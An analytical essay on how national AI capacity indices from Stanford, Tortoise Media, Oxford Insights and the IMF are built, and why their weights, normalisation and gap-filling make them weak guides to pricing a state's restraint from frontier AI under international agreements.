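# National AI capacity indices and what they say about a state's chance of reaching the AI frontier

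## Country indices and what pricing restraint would need

A composite index combines many separate measurements into one number per country. Governments, newspapers and international bodies have long used such indices to compare states on competitiveness or innovation, and several publishers now do the same for artificial intelligence (AI). Examples include the Global AI Vibrancy Tool from Stanford University, the Global AI Index from the news company Tortoise Media, the Government AI Readiness Index from the consultancy Oxford Insights, and the AI Preparedness Index from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, a survey for the think tank Portulans Institute, covers all four and says such indices are meant to inform policy, show where a national AI sector is strong or weak, and promote accountability.

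Negotiators might also want country indices for agreements to restrain AI development. Several recent proposals would have states stop developing the most capable AI, at least for a while. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes draft treaty text that would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans, possibly for decades. In 2026 Semafor reported on a plan from the AI Futures Project, a research group under the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, for the United States and China to pause frontier research together. The frontier means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date.

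States that agree not to develop frontier AI give something up, and some will want something in return. Whatever a state is offered for agreeing, in any form, is its price of restraint. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, mentions distributing AI-related resources and technology to draw in states that are not at the forefront. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* uses the term "benefit sharing" for efforts to widen international access to what AI yields. Any such offer raises the question of why one state should receive more than another. None of the four publishers built its index to answer that question, although a published score for each country can look like a ready answer.

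### How an index is made

The standard manual is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It sets out ten steps, from defining the concept to drawing the charts. The core of the work is to choose indicators, normalise, weight and aggregate them, and rank the results.

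An indicator is a single measurement, such as the number of AI patents granted. OECD guidance recommends that an index's builder define the concept before looking for data, then pick indicators that fit the definition. It also warns that an index of innovation performance should count new products but leave out research spending, because spending is an input and products are an output. The same choice arises for AI, where engineers and data centres are inputs and models are outputs. The builder must also decide whether to divide by population or economic output, which can lift a small rich state above a large one. Where a country has no data, the builder often fills the gap with an estimate, such as the median of the other countries' values.

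Most builders sort their indicators into pillars, named groups that they score first and combine afterwards.

Patents come in counts and data centres in gigawatts, so the builder has to put them on a common scale before adding them. The usual way is min-max normalisation, which gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100:

normalised value = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

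One extreme country can distort this scale because it sets the end point for all the others. Using ranks instead avoids this problem but discards how far apart countries' scores are.

A weight is the share that an indicator contributes to its pillar's score, or a pillar to the index's score. An indicator's effective weight is its weight within the pillar multiplied by the pillar's weight in the index, so an indicator that makes up half of a pillar that counts for a fifth of the index has an effective weight of 10%. Builders can set weights with statistical methods or panels of experts, but the OECD authors hold that weights are value judgements whichever method is used. Equal weights are a judgement too, because giving every indicator the same weight makes a pillar with ten indicators count five times as much as a pillar with two.

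Finally the builder aggregates, usually by taking the weighted average of the normalised values, and sorts countries by the result.

An invented case shows how much hangs on the weights. Two countries have two indicators each.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents granted in a year | 900 | 600 |
| Data-centre power | 2 gigawatts | 5 gigawatts |
| Patents, normalised | 100 | 0 |
| Data-centre power, normalised | 0 | 100 |
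| Score with patents at 60%, power at 40% | 60 | 40 |
| Score with patents at 40%, power at 60% | 40 | 60 |

Moving a fifth of the total weight from patents to power reversed the order, although neither country had changed. Min-max scaling also gives the leading country 100 however large its lead is, so country A would still score 100 for patents if it had 601 of them, or 60,000.

The ranking also depends on which countries are included. If a country C with no patents and no data centres is added, and patents keep their 60% weight, zero becomes the bottom of both scales. Country B's 600 patents are then worth 67 points instead of none, and country A's 2 gigawatts are worth 40. Adding C therefore puts B ahead of A, by 80 to 76, and A regains the lead only if patents carry more than about 64% of the weight.

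In a weighted average, a surplus on one indicator can make up for a shortage on another, and the weights set how much. A country that scores 90 and 10 on two equally weighted indicators averages 50, the same as a country that scores 50 on both. The OECD describes alternatives that limit this, such as the geometric average (for two indicators, the square root of their product), which gives the first country 30 and the second 50. The choice of average matters for frontier AI if some inputs are indispensable, because no number of university courses would then make up for a lack of chips.

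### What a price of restraint depends on

A state that could develop frontier AI holds something like an option in finance, a right to act that it need not use. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this theory to the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of work. A treaty takes the option away. The simplest price for it is the chance of success multiplied by what success is worth:

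P = p × V

Here P is the price of restraint, and V is the value of success to the state, net of what it would have spent to get there. The letter p stands for the state's frontier odds: the probability that the state, or a developer based in it, would reach the frontier by a stated date without an agreement. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use the same two quantities, p and V, to consider whether a state would enter a treaty. The state's decision depends on its chance of winning the race outside the treaty and on the value of winning, and concessions can change its decision.

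The formula follows from a comparison. Write U₁ for the state's position if it reaches the frontier without an agreement, U₀ for its position if it tries and falls short, and Uₐ for its position inside the agreement before any payment. A state that cares only about expected value is indifferent between signing and refusing when

Uₐ + P = p × U₁ + (1 − p) × U₀

If falling short outside the agreement is no better or worse than signing, U₀ equals Uₐ, and the equation reduces to P = p × (U₁ − Uₐ), where U₁ − Uₐ is V.

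That condition is a strong one, because a state that loses a race its rivals win may be much worse off than if everyone had stopped. The lowest price it would accept then falls by (1 − p) × (Uₐ − U₀), and for a state with poor odds and a great fear of its rivals, the price could be zero or negative. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading and a following country in which both gain from mutual restraint, through lower catastrophe risk and lower development costs. Neither side needs compensation to want the deal, and the difficulty is deterring secret cheating. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* instead models players who race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off, because being beaten would be worse still. Voluntary pauses are unlikely to work in that model because they don't change the payoffs, and a side payment is one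 way to change them. So p × V is best treated as a starting point, reasonable for a state that compares reaching the frontier with doing without it and cares little about who else gets there.

Agreement on p would not settle the price either, because the parties may value success differently. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that signatories hold similar beliefs about the economic benefits of unrestricted development, which it takes to be a substantial and lasting rise in growth rates. Without that shared belief, two governments could agree on p and still disagree widely on the price. A national capacity index can, at most, help estimate p.

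But p has no value until somebody fixes a date and defines what counts as reaching the frontier. The frontier moves, so a model that is there in January may be well behind by December, and a state's chance of getting there by 2028 differs from its chance by 2040. Gan uses a measure that would help, the calendar lag, which is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. A negotiator could use it to define the event precisely, for example as a developer based in the state having a model no more than six months behind the leader's by 31 December 2030. People can give a probability for that event and, if the state stays outside any agreement, later check whether it happened.

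A state's chance of catching the leader depends on more than its current gap, and an estimate that is right when an agreement is signed can be badly wrong two years later. In Gan's worked scenario, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that halted. About 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, the spread of the leader's know-how, which fades as the gap closes. A follower equally far behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. If both states pause while their stocks of chips keep growing, the original follower's catch-up time drops from 12 months to 5.74 after two years. Gan presents these figures as a scenario, not as estimates of any country's capabilities, so only the mechanism carries over to real states.

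An index score is a different kind of quantity from a probability. Under min-max normalisation, a country at the bottom on every indicator scores 0 even if it has some chance of reaching the frontier, and a country at the top on all of them scores 100 even if it is not certain to get there. A score of 60 does not mean twice the chance of a score of 30, whereas in the price formula doubling p must double P. A score can fall because another country improved or joined the list, as when country A's lead vanished above. It also describes a past year and is not tied to any future date. Seven of the nine AI measurement projects in Puerta Pereira's survey produce an overall score by adding or averaging their components, and none of the scoring rules he sets out yields a probability. Ranks are even less suitable because they show that there is a gap between the leader and the next state but not how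 large it is. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that states' incentives on entering an agreement may depend sensitively on the size of that gap.

### Six tests for a score

An analyst could still try to convert index scores into a state's odds of reaching the frontier, or use them as one piece of evidence among several. Whether either would be defensible depends on the answers to six questions.

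- Does the index measure the right thing? Frontier odds concern the ability to build the most capable models, and a country can be very well prepared to use AI that others have built. Puerta Pereira labels Stanford's tool a measure of supply, the Oxford Insights and IMF indices measures of demand, and Tortoise's a measure of both.

- Is it stable? If a different but equally reasonable set of weights moves a state several places, the payment would rest on the builder's taste. The OECD authors recommend recalculating an index with other indicators, normalisation methods, weights and ways of averaging, and publishing the range of ranks that results.

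- Does it predict? Countries with high scores should go on to reach the frontier more often than countries with low ones, and any odds drawn from the scores should be calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. A correlation can flatter an index here. The OECD authors relate the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index to income per head across OECD countries and find that one accounts for 47% of the variation in the other, but they add that this leaves open which causes which. They also point out that many indices already contain the thing they are compared with. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, list notable machine learning models among Stanford's indicators, so a fair test of that index against the record of model-building would have to take them out.

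- Can it be checked? A state that stands to lose money over a score will want to recompute it from the raw data. That takes published data, published weights and a record of every gap the builder filled.

- Can it be manipulated? A state that is paid according to its odds gains from looking closer to the frontier than it is, and the states that pay gain from the opposite. Some indicators are much cheaper to move than others: passing an AI law costs less than building a data centre, and does less for the odds. Builders have discretion as well, and the OECD authors list misuse in support of a desired policy among the drawbacks of composite indices.

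- Would both sides accept it? The OECD authors rest the justification of an index on its fitness for purpose and on acceptance by peers. They consider it feasible to let experts, citizens and politicians set weights where a national policy gives them a common basis, and say that in international comparisons such a basis is often missing or contradictory. For a later index of its own, the OECD had an expert group advise on both the variables and the weights. Those experts did not have to agree on what one of their governments would pay another.

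## How Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool scores countries

Stanford publishes the formulas, weights and data coverage behind its country scores, so an outsider can work out how much each measurement counts. This makes the Global AI Vibrancy Tool a good first case for the tests above.

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) ranks 36 countries overall in the Vibrancy Tool, a separate supplement to its annual AI Index report. The report's ninth edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), came out in April. Its nine chapters cover subjects such as research, investment and policy, and compare countries one measure at a time. Newspapers often confuse the tool with the report. Infobae's *Cuáles son los 36 países que están liderando el desarrollo* (2026) calls the ranking Stanford's "AI Index". *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University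 Global AI Vibrancy tool* (2025), an agency story in Daily Excelsior, attributes it to the "Global AI Index report", which is nearly the name of Tortoise's rival product.

The confusion matters because the two products can give opposite impressions. In Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024), the article that launched the current tool, China is a distant second and the United States is "quickly pulling away". In the 2026 report, Stanford HAI finds that the gap in model performance between the two countries has "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. Both findings can be true because the tool adds up the size and activity of a national AI sector, while the report compared each country's best models. For judging a country's chance of reaching the frontier, the gap between the best models is at least as relevant as the size of its AI sector.

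### Forty-two indicators in eight pillars

Fattorini and colleagues define AI vibrancy as the level of activity, development and impact of AI technologies within a country. This is broader than the ability to build a leading model, because it includes activity such as passing AI laws and discussing AI on social media.

The 2024 version of the tool has 42 indicators in eight pillars. Each indicator had to be relevant, significant, accurate, traceable from year to year and available for enough countries. These conditions ruled out some data the Stanford team wanted to use. Surveys on the share of businesses that use AI covered too few countries, and opinion pollsters changed their questions and did not repeat their polls every year. The public opinion pillar therefore measures social media posts.

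The team applies min-max normalisation to every indicator. It then takes a weighted average twice, first of the indicators within each pillar and then of the pillars:

pillar score = sum of (indicator weight × normalised value) ÷ sum of indicator weights

country score = sum of (pillar weight × pillar score) ÷ sum of pillar weights

Both sets of weights run from 0 to 10. The default pillar weights add up to 35, so a pillar with a weight of 10 counts for 10/35 of the score.

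| Pillar | Indicators | Examples | Weight (0–10) | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 13 | Publications, patents, models | 10 | 28.6% |
| Economy | 10 | Investment, hiring, new companies | 8 | 22.9% |
| Infrastructure | 4 | Supercomputers, internet speed | 6 | 17.1% |
| Policy and governance | 3 | National strategy, laws passed | 4 | 11.4% |
| Responsible AI | 6 | Conference papers on safety and fairness | 2 | 5.7% |
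| Education | 2 | AI degree courses taught in English | 2 | 5.7% |
| Public opinion | 3 | Volume and tone of social media posts | 2 | 5.7% |
| Diversity | 1 | Balance of women and men in AI work | 1 | 2.9% |

### Four people set the weights

The abstract of the 2024 paper attributes the weights to a panel of experts, which consisted of four senior members of the AI Index team. Each member allocated weights separately, and the team took the median for every pillar and indicator. With four members, the median is the average of the middle two weights and leaves out the highest and lowest. The paper reports the medians but not the individual weights, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

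The four also considered both how much a pillar matters and how good its data are. Fattorini and colleagues write that the group thought education and responsible AI relatively important, but gave both lower weights because the data covered some nations better than others. Their coverage table only partly fits that explanation, since it has figures for all 36 countries on every responsible AI indicator and for more than 90% of them on both education indicators. An appendix gives reasons that fit better: responsible AI papers may already count under research and development, and a measure based on courses taught in English favours English-speaking countries.

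Infrastructure is the pillar that matters most for a state's chance of reaching the frontier. The team calls it critical but weighted it no higher than 6 because they had no figures on data centres. The policy pillar got 4, partly because they had no data on government AI budgets. Infrastructure's 17.1% share therefore reflects what the team could measure in 2024, not a view that computing power matters less than the economy pillar's mix of investment and hiring. A negotiator would be wrong to read the weights as a theory of what produces advanced AI.

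Three indicators have a weight of zero because fewer than 40% of countries had data: the share of job postings that ask for AI skills, the share of a country's models that are openly accessible, and the balance between university and company model-building. So only 39 of the 42 indicators can affect the default score.

### What each indicator is worth

The paper prints indicator weights and pillar weights in separate tables. Combining them gives the effective weights, and some are surprising.

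| Indicator | Weight within pillar | Pillar's share | Effective weight | Effective weight for 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer capacity | 27.0% | 17.1% | 4.6% | 6.3% |
| Semiconductor exports | 27.0% | 17.1% | 4.6% | none |
| National AI strategy | 38.5% | 11.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| AI laws passed | 38.5% | 11.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Number of supercomputers | 24.3% | 17.1% | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| Internet download speed | 21.6% | 17.1% | 3.7% | 5.1% |
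| Notable machine learning models | 12.9% | 28.6% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Private investment in AI | 15.9% | 22.9% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Social media sentiment about AI | 39.1% | 5.7% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Foundation models | 4.3% | 28.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The last column differs because no country had a figure for semiconductor exports in 2023. When an indicator is missing for every country, the team drops it. The pillar formula divides by the remaining weights, so the dropped weight is spread over the other infrastructure indicators. The two supercomputer indicators together rose from 8.8% of the score to 12.1%. The export indicator was a loose proxy for AI hardware, since it counts diodes, transistors and light-sensitive devices, including solar cells.

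Research and development is the heaviest pillar, but its weight is split among 13 indicators, while the policy pillar has only three. As a result, whether a country has an AI strategy carries more weight than how many models it builds. A country with a strategy scores 100 on that indicator and a country without one scores 0, so a document that takes little effort to write adds 4.4 points to the overall score. That is more than the 4.25 points that separated the United Arab Emirates in fifth place from Japan in ninth in 2023.

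Notable models and foundation models together make up 4.9% of the score. Notable models come from a catalogue kept by the research group Epoch AI, and foundation models are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. The team kept the weight of foundation models low because its sources are mostly in English and miss some countries' work. Both indicators are plain counts, so a country with one frontier model would get the same credit as a country with one modest model that made the list.

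### When one country is far ahead

For 2023 the tool gave the United States 70.06 points, China 40.17, the United Kingdom 27.21 and India 25.54. Singapore came tenth with 18.15. The United States led China by nearly 30 points, while the gap between third and tenth place was about 9.

Min-max normalisation produces much of this pattern. In 2023, American developers released 61 notable models and Chinese developers released 15. If the lowest country released none, the United States scores 100 on that indicator and China scores 24.6. Private investment was $67.22 billion in the United States and $7.76 billion in China, which gives China about 11.5 on the same assumption. China was granted nearly three times as many patents as the United States, which is one reason the United States scored 70 overall rather than closer to 100.

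The scale for notable models tops out at the leader's 61, which leaves little difference between the scores of lower-ranked countries. Each notable model adds about 0.06 points to a country's final score, so going from none to three would add only 0.18 points, even though a state's first serious models greatly improve its odds of reaching the frontier.

Their scores depend instead on indicators where countries are spread more evenly, such as internet speed, or on rates that do not grow with a country's size, such as AI hiring relative to other hiring, the share of LinkedIn members with AI skills, and the net migration of AI workers. The hiring rate measures growth over the previous year, so a country that starts from a small base can score high on it. The United Arab Emirates reached fifth place in 2023 partly because of migration, a fairly even gender balance and fast internet. It was also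 among the top three countries for two kinds of investment, minority stakes and public share offerings, each worth up to 2.5 points. France, the home of the model developer Mistral, was 0.18 points behind. Fattorini and colleagues acknowledge that one unusual year can change a country's ranking, and they plan to use averages over three or five years.

A country's min-max score can fall sharply even as its investment grows. Stanford HAI puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. China's figure is 60% higher than in 2023, yet on the same formula its normalised value would drop from about 11.5 to 4.3. Stanford HAI adds that private figures probably understate China's total spending because they leave out government guidance funds, which are state-backed vehicles that invest in chosen industries.

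### Three sub-indices and a per-capita view

The tool also offers three narrower scores that use the same default weights on a subset of the indicators.

| Sub-index, 2023 | Indicators | First | Second | Also in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 15 | United States, 79.20 | China, 53.08 | Japan, 16.96 |
| Economic competitiveness | 9 | United States, 59.27 | China, 27.09 | Luxembourg, 26.25 |
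| Policy, governance and public engagement | 6 | United States, 63.14 | United Kingdom, 60.21 | Belgium, 55.92 |

The innovation sub-index is the closest to what a negotiator would want, since it leaves out laws, social media and investment. But if it keeps the relative weights of the two pillars it draws on, internet download speed makes up 11.1% of it for 2023, slightly more than the roughly 10.7% from notable and foundation models.

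Luxembourg ranks third on economic competitiveness, less than one point behind China. It was among the top three countries on AI hiring, talent concentration and migration. These three rates carry 28.6% of the sub-index's weight, so they could account for nearly all of Luxembourg's 26.25 points. The sub-index mixes measures of size with measures of intensity, so intensity alone can give a small country a high score, even if its AI industry is much smaller than China's.

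China's score is 57% of the American score on the full index, 67% on innovation and 46% on economic competitiveness. If the two governments agreed to payments in proportion to their scores, China would receive almost 50% more, relative to the United States, under the innovation sub-index than under economic competitiveness.

Users can also divide the indicators by population, which changes the ranking almost completely. Luxembourg leads with 46.84, Singapore has 43.72 and the United States drops to 27.29. Finland, Ireland and Israel also do well. The per-capita scores are useful for judging how deeply AI has entered a country's economy and public life. They are a poor guide to a country's chance of reaching the frontier, because training a leading model takes a large total amount of computing power and money, whatever the country's population. A small, rich state would have reason to prefer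 the per-capita ranking, and Stanford offers both as standard views.

### Gaps filled from other countries' figures

The team fills gaps in the data with that year's median across all countries. Fattorini and colleagues argue that this keeps the data as complete as possible and introduces less bias than more complicated estimates might.

In 2023 the team had data for Russia on 23 of 42 indicators, or 55%. One of the 19 missing indicators, semiconductor exports, was missing for every country. For the other 18, the rule for missing data calls for a value from the middle of the field, although a few of those indicators may have a weight of zero. Russia's coverage was 79% a year earlier, so about ten indicators went from measured to missing, and part of any change in its score over that period reflects the loss of data.

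The team normally requires 70% coverage, averaged over three years. Russia, Estonia, Malaysia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Turkey missed that threshold, but the team included them for their strategic importance and warned readers to treat their results with caution.

The effect of filling in a missing value with the median depends on the indicator. For a count that one country dominates, such as private investment, the median is close to zero, so the estimate adds almost nothing to the score. For a rate, the median might be 40 out of 100, which adds 0.9 points at the hiring rate's effective weight of 2.2%. That is several times the gap between France and the United Arab Emirates. The median overstates the score of a country that is weak on the missing indicators and understates the score of a strong one, and a country whose government does not release the data could be either.

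The rule for filling gaps with the median may have a stranger effect on the foundation model and supercomputer data. The coverage table shows 100% for notable models, so the team evidently entered a zero for countries that had none. For foundation models it shows 42%, or 15 countries. Read literally, the rule gives the other 21 countries the median of those 15, so a country with no recorded foundation model gets credit for a few. The same would apply to the supercomputer indicators, where 27 countries have data. The points involved are probably few, since the leader's total is much larger than the median in both cases. But a state disputing its score would quickly find the error, if it is one, and a payment formula would have to specify whether these gaps count as zeros.

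Taiwan has no score because it is not among the tool's 36 countries. Stanford HAI notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

### Supercomputers as a measure of computing power

Both supercomputer indicators come from the Top500, a twice-yearly list of the 500 fastest machines, ranked by their measured speed (Rmax) on a standard mathematical benchmark. Operators choose whether to submit results. A company that trains AI models on its own cluster has little to gain from submitting, and one that rents computing power from a cloud provider may have no machine to enter.

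If large private clusters are missing, some countries' scores are distorted more than others. Suppose the United States already has the highest recorded capacity. Adding its private clusters could not raise its value above 100 but would lower every other country's, so leaving them out would make the American lead look smaller than it is. A country whose companies have large unlisted clusters but whose government owns few supercomputers would lose points. A country with one big public machine for weather forecasting or physics would get credit for hardware that nobody intends to use for training a frontier model. These errors would affect 12.1% of the 2023 score and distort the measure of computing capacity, the input that matters most to a state's chance of reaching the frontier.

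Better data are becoming available. The 2026 report counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but a small server hall counts the same as a campus that draws a gigawatt. The power capacity of a country's AI data centres would be a more useful indicator. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 29.6 gigawatts.

### The answer that users can change the weights

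Stanford HAI answers complaints about the tool's weighting by pointing out that users can set their own weights. In the launch article, Vanessa Parli, HAI's director of research, calls the tool unique among national AI indices in this respect, although the team's own comparison table also marks Tortoise's index as customisable. She says the team recognised that people differ about what defines a country's standing in AI. On the tool's landing page, the team presents the default weights as its own assessment and invites users to change them with sliders. Fattorini and colleagues add that all the data are public.

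Adjustable weights work well for a researcher or a minister planning a budget. Someone who thinks social media sentiment is irrelevant can set its weight to zero and see what changes. The sliders don't help two governments that need a single figure, because each would choose the weights that suited it, and a dispute about money would become a dispute about weights. The sliders also leave other choices fixed. Users can switch to the per-capita view, but the 2024 paper mentions a feature for testing different ways of filling gaps in the data only as a possible later addition.

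The data are public in that anyone can download the indicator values and repeat the arithmetic using the published weights and coverage tables. Repeating the measurements is harder, because private companies supply many of them. The economy, education, diversity and public opinion pillars, which make up 37% of the score, draw on LinkedIn, the course directory Studyportals and the data firms Quid and Lightcast. A finance ministry could verify that Stanford had averaged the numbers correctly, but it could not recount LinkedIn's members or the share deals in Quid's database. A government that distrusted American companies would probably trust only the arithmetic.

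### The November 2025 release

Stanford revised the tool a year after the relaunch, extending the data through 2024, refining indicator coverage and streamlining the set of indicators (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*).

The details come from press accounts, which are weaker evidence. According to AI Spectrum India's *India ranks third in Global AI Vibrancy Index*, the team cut the scoring indicators from 42 to 23 and merged those on education, the workforce and diversity into a single talent pillar. The agency story in Daily Excelsior also lists seven pillars: research and development, responsible AI, economy, talent, policy and governance, public opinion, and infrastructure. Free Press Journal's *AI Summit 2026* (2026) still cites country positions on social media sentiment and GitHub projects, so those measures remain in the tool in some form.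 C4S Courses, an Indian exam-preparation site, reports that selected indicators now cover 67 countries, although the ranking still has 36.

The effective weights worked out above apply only to the 2024 method. The cut from 39 indicators to 23 raised the average effective weight from 2.6% to 4.3%, so a flaw in any one source now distorts scores more on average. But if the team dropped the indicators with the least coverage, there should be fewer missing values to fill in.

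Infobae reports 2024 scores under the new method of 78.60 for the United States, 36.95 for China, 21.59 for India, 17.24 for South Korea and 16.64 for the United Kingdom. The American lead over China is now almost 42 points, up from 30 in the earlier release's figures for 2023. It is not possible to tell from the published totals alone how much of that increase comes from events in 2024 and how much from the revision, which also changed the order of countries for 2023. Scores lower down the ranking are closer together than before. Brazil, in sixteenth place with 12.74 points, is less than 9 points behind India in third. Luxembourg is twelfth, one place ahead of France.

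The year labels on these figures are another source of error. The 2025 release describes 2024, but AI Spectrum India presents the same result as a 2025 ranking with data through 2025. A treaty that referred to "the 2025 score" would have to specify whether it meant the year of release or the year of the data.

In April 2026 Stanford HAI promised to update the tool by the end of the year. In mid-November the latest release on its site was still the one from 2025, with scores for 2024.

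## How the Tortoise, Oxford Insights and IMF indices score countries

Stanford's scores mostly reflect how large and active a country's AI sector is, and Tortoise Media measures something similar. Oxford Insights and the IMF assess how well a government or an economy could use AI.

India's rank varies widely between indices. It came third in Stanford's November 2025 release, 27th of 195 countries in the Oxford Insights index (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026) and, according to NDTV, 72nd of 174 in the IMF's.

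### Tortoise's measure of capacity

Tortoise released its first Global AI Index in December 2019, covering 54 countries. Three governments had asked for something detailed enough to help them set and track their AI strategies, according to Alexandra Mousavizadeh, who directed the project and did not name them (Zicari, 2020, *On The Global AI Index. Interview with Alexandra Mousavizadeh*). Her team picked countries that had made AI a national priority, for example by publishing a strategy or appointing a minister, and for which data had begun to appear.

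The index measures "capacity", which Mousavizadeh explains as the ability to generate and sustain AI solutions now and in the future. This is the closest of the four indices' concepts to a state's chance of reaching the frontier, because it covers producing AI as well as using it. The scores are not forecasts, however. In the first edition the United States had almost twice as many points as China, and Mousavizadeh said that experts expected China to overtake it within five to ten years. Nobody could have worked out that estimate from the scores.

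Tortoise groups its indicators into seven sub-pillars under three pillars. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024) lists the weights for the 2023 edition, which covered 62 countries.

| Pillar | Sub-pillar | Weight in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation (40%) | Research | 26% |
| | Development | 14% |
| Implementation (32%) | Talent | 15% |
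| | Infrastructure | 11% |
| | Operating environment | 6% |
| Investment (28%) | Commercial ventures | 24% |
| | Government strategy | 4% |

Research and commercial ventures make up half of a country's Tortoise score. Government strategy makes up 4%, compared with 11.4% for the policy pillar in Stanford's 2024 method, so a new strategy document adds less to a country's Tortoise score than to its Stanford score.

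Tortoise also separates scale, a country's total capacity, from intensity, its capacity relative to its population and the size of its economy. The first edition had a ranking for each, and Mousavizadeh called the two very different. According to SecurityInformed, the 2024 edition combines indicators of both. Scale is the better guide to a country's chance of reaching the frontier, for the same reason that Stanford's per-capita ranking is a poor one. Intensity may help explain why Singapore came third in 2023, ahead of the United Kingdom and Canada.

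### Weights that depend on the data

Mousavizadeh says her team set the weights through advisory boards and public discussions, where experts gave most importance to talent, research and investment. She accepts that the weights are subjective, but says tests showed they mattered little compared with the data. That may hold for countries with very different scores, but small changes in the weights can reorder countries with similar ones. Campello and colleagues swapped Canada and South Korea in the 2023 ranking by moving one percentage point of weight from operating environment to infrastructure.

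The weights also reflect how complete the data are. When many countries have no figure for an indicator, Tortoise estimates the missing values and gives the indicator less weight, because it has less confidence in the result. This is a reasonable precaution for a newspaper ranking, but in a payment formula an indicator would count for less whenever governments stopped reporting it, however important it was for building AI. Infrastructure's 11% weight in 2023 may partly reflect which data Tortoise had managed to find, since in 2020 Mousavizadeh still hoped to add figures on trade in computing hardware and on chip designs.

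About 4.5% of the values in the first edition were missing, and Tortoise filled them in four ways:

- It entered zero where a blank most likely meant that a country had none of something, such as Grandmasters, the top rank on the data-science competition site Kaggle.
- It used an average where the indicator does not depend on the size of the country.
- It carried forward the last known figure.
- It estimated the value with a statistical model based on population, economic output and similar facts.

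The rule for zeros avoids the likely flaw in how Stanford treats missing foundation models. The statistical model, however, gives a country the value that is normal for its size and wealth, so it can't detect an unusually large government AI effort. Mousavizadeh estimates that governments have publicly announced plans to spend more than $35 billion over a decade, $22 billion of it from China, and thinks defence departments may have secretly allocated much more. An index that relies on public sources would miss the secret money, and a state negotiating over its chance of reaching the frontier would have no reason to disclose it.

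### Saudi Arabia's jump in the 2024 edition

Tortoise published the fifth edition of its index on 19 September 2024, with 122 indicators from 24 data sources, according to IP Wave's *Who is Leading Global AI?*. It covers 83 countries. A year later, Puerta Pereira still listed the index under Tortoise's name. Anyone using the fifth edition in late 2026 would rely on data at least two years old.

Saudi Arabia rose from 31st to 14th in that edition and kept first place for government strategy (Middle East AI News, *Saudi Arabia ranks 1st for government strategy in Global AI Index 2024*, 2024). Its other rankings were 7th for commercial ventures, 26th for development, 29th for infrastructure, 41st for operating environment, 42nd for research and 60th for talent, according to EnterpriseAM.

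If Tortoise kept roughly the same weights as in 2023, research and talent made up about 41% of the score. A country that ranked 42nd on research and 60th on talent still finished 14th of 83. Investment may have made up for its shortage of researchers, which a weighted average allows, and mid-ranked countries may have scored so similarly that a low rank lost it few points. A developer trying to reach the frontier could not make up for a shortage of researchers with investment so easily, because it needs people who know how to train large models as well as money to pay them.

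Money does not guarantee access to chips either. Iida and colleagues write that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched HUMAIN, a company meant to cover the whole AI supply chain, in 2025, and that the US Commerce Department approved exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Saudi companies the same year. Saudi Arabia's odds of reaching the AI frontier therefore depend partly on US export approval. If the United States were also a party to the agreement, it could change the odds it was bargaining over.

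In a single year, the United Arab Emirates rose from 28th to 20th overall, from 34th to 12th for research and from 39th to 9th for development. Tortoise had also added new indicators and 21 countries, so the ranks alone do not show how much of the rise came from changes in the Emirates.

### Oxford Insights rebuilds its index

Oxford Insights works with many governments on AI, and for years its index measured how ready governments were to use AI in public services.

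UCLA's *Data Critique* explains that the 2024 Oxford Insights index grouped 40 indicators into three pillars: government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The index took an unweighted average at every level, so each pillar made up a third of the score.

For 2025, Iida and colleagues redefined the index to measure how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public, including in education, health care and the wider economy. They also wanted it to cover how governments deal with the harms of AI. The new version has 69 indicators, grouped into 14 dimensions and then six pillars.

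- Policy capacity covers a national AI strategy, the money behind it and international cooperation.
- AI infrastructure covers computing power and access to good data.
- Governance covers rules and principles, and help with complying with them.
- Public sector adoption covers digital government and the use of AI in it.
- Development and diffusion covers the AI industry, skilled workers and the spread of AI through the economy.
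- Resilience covers preparation for social, economic and security risks.

The published scores imply weights of 25% each for AI infrastructure and for development and diffusion, 15% each for governance and for public sector adoption, and 10% each for policy capacity and for resilience. Weighting the six pillar scores this way reproduces the published totals of ten countries, from the United States to Peru, to within 0.01 points.

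Iida and colleagues call their framework normative, meaning it sets out what governments should attend to. This makes it awkward to use for setting payments for restraint. Governance and resilience together make up a quarter of the score, and a government scores higher on both by regulating AI and preparing for its risks, neither of which brings a state closer to the frontier. If payments followed the score, a state would receive more for precautions it had already taken.

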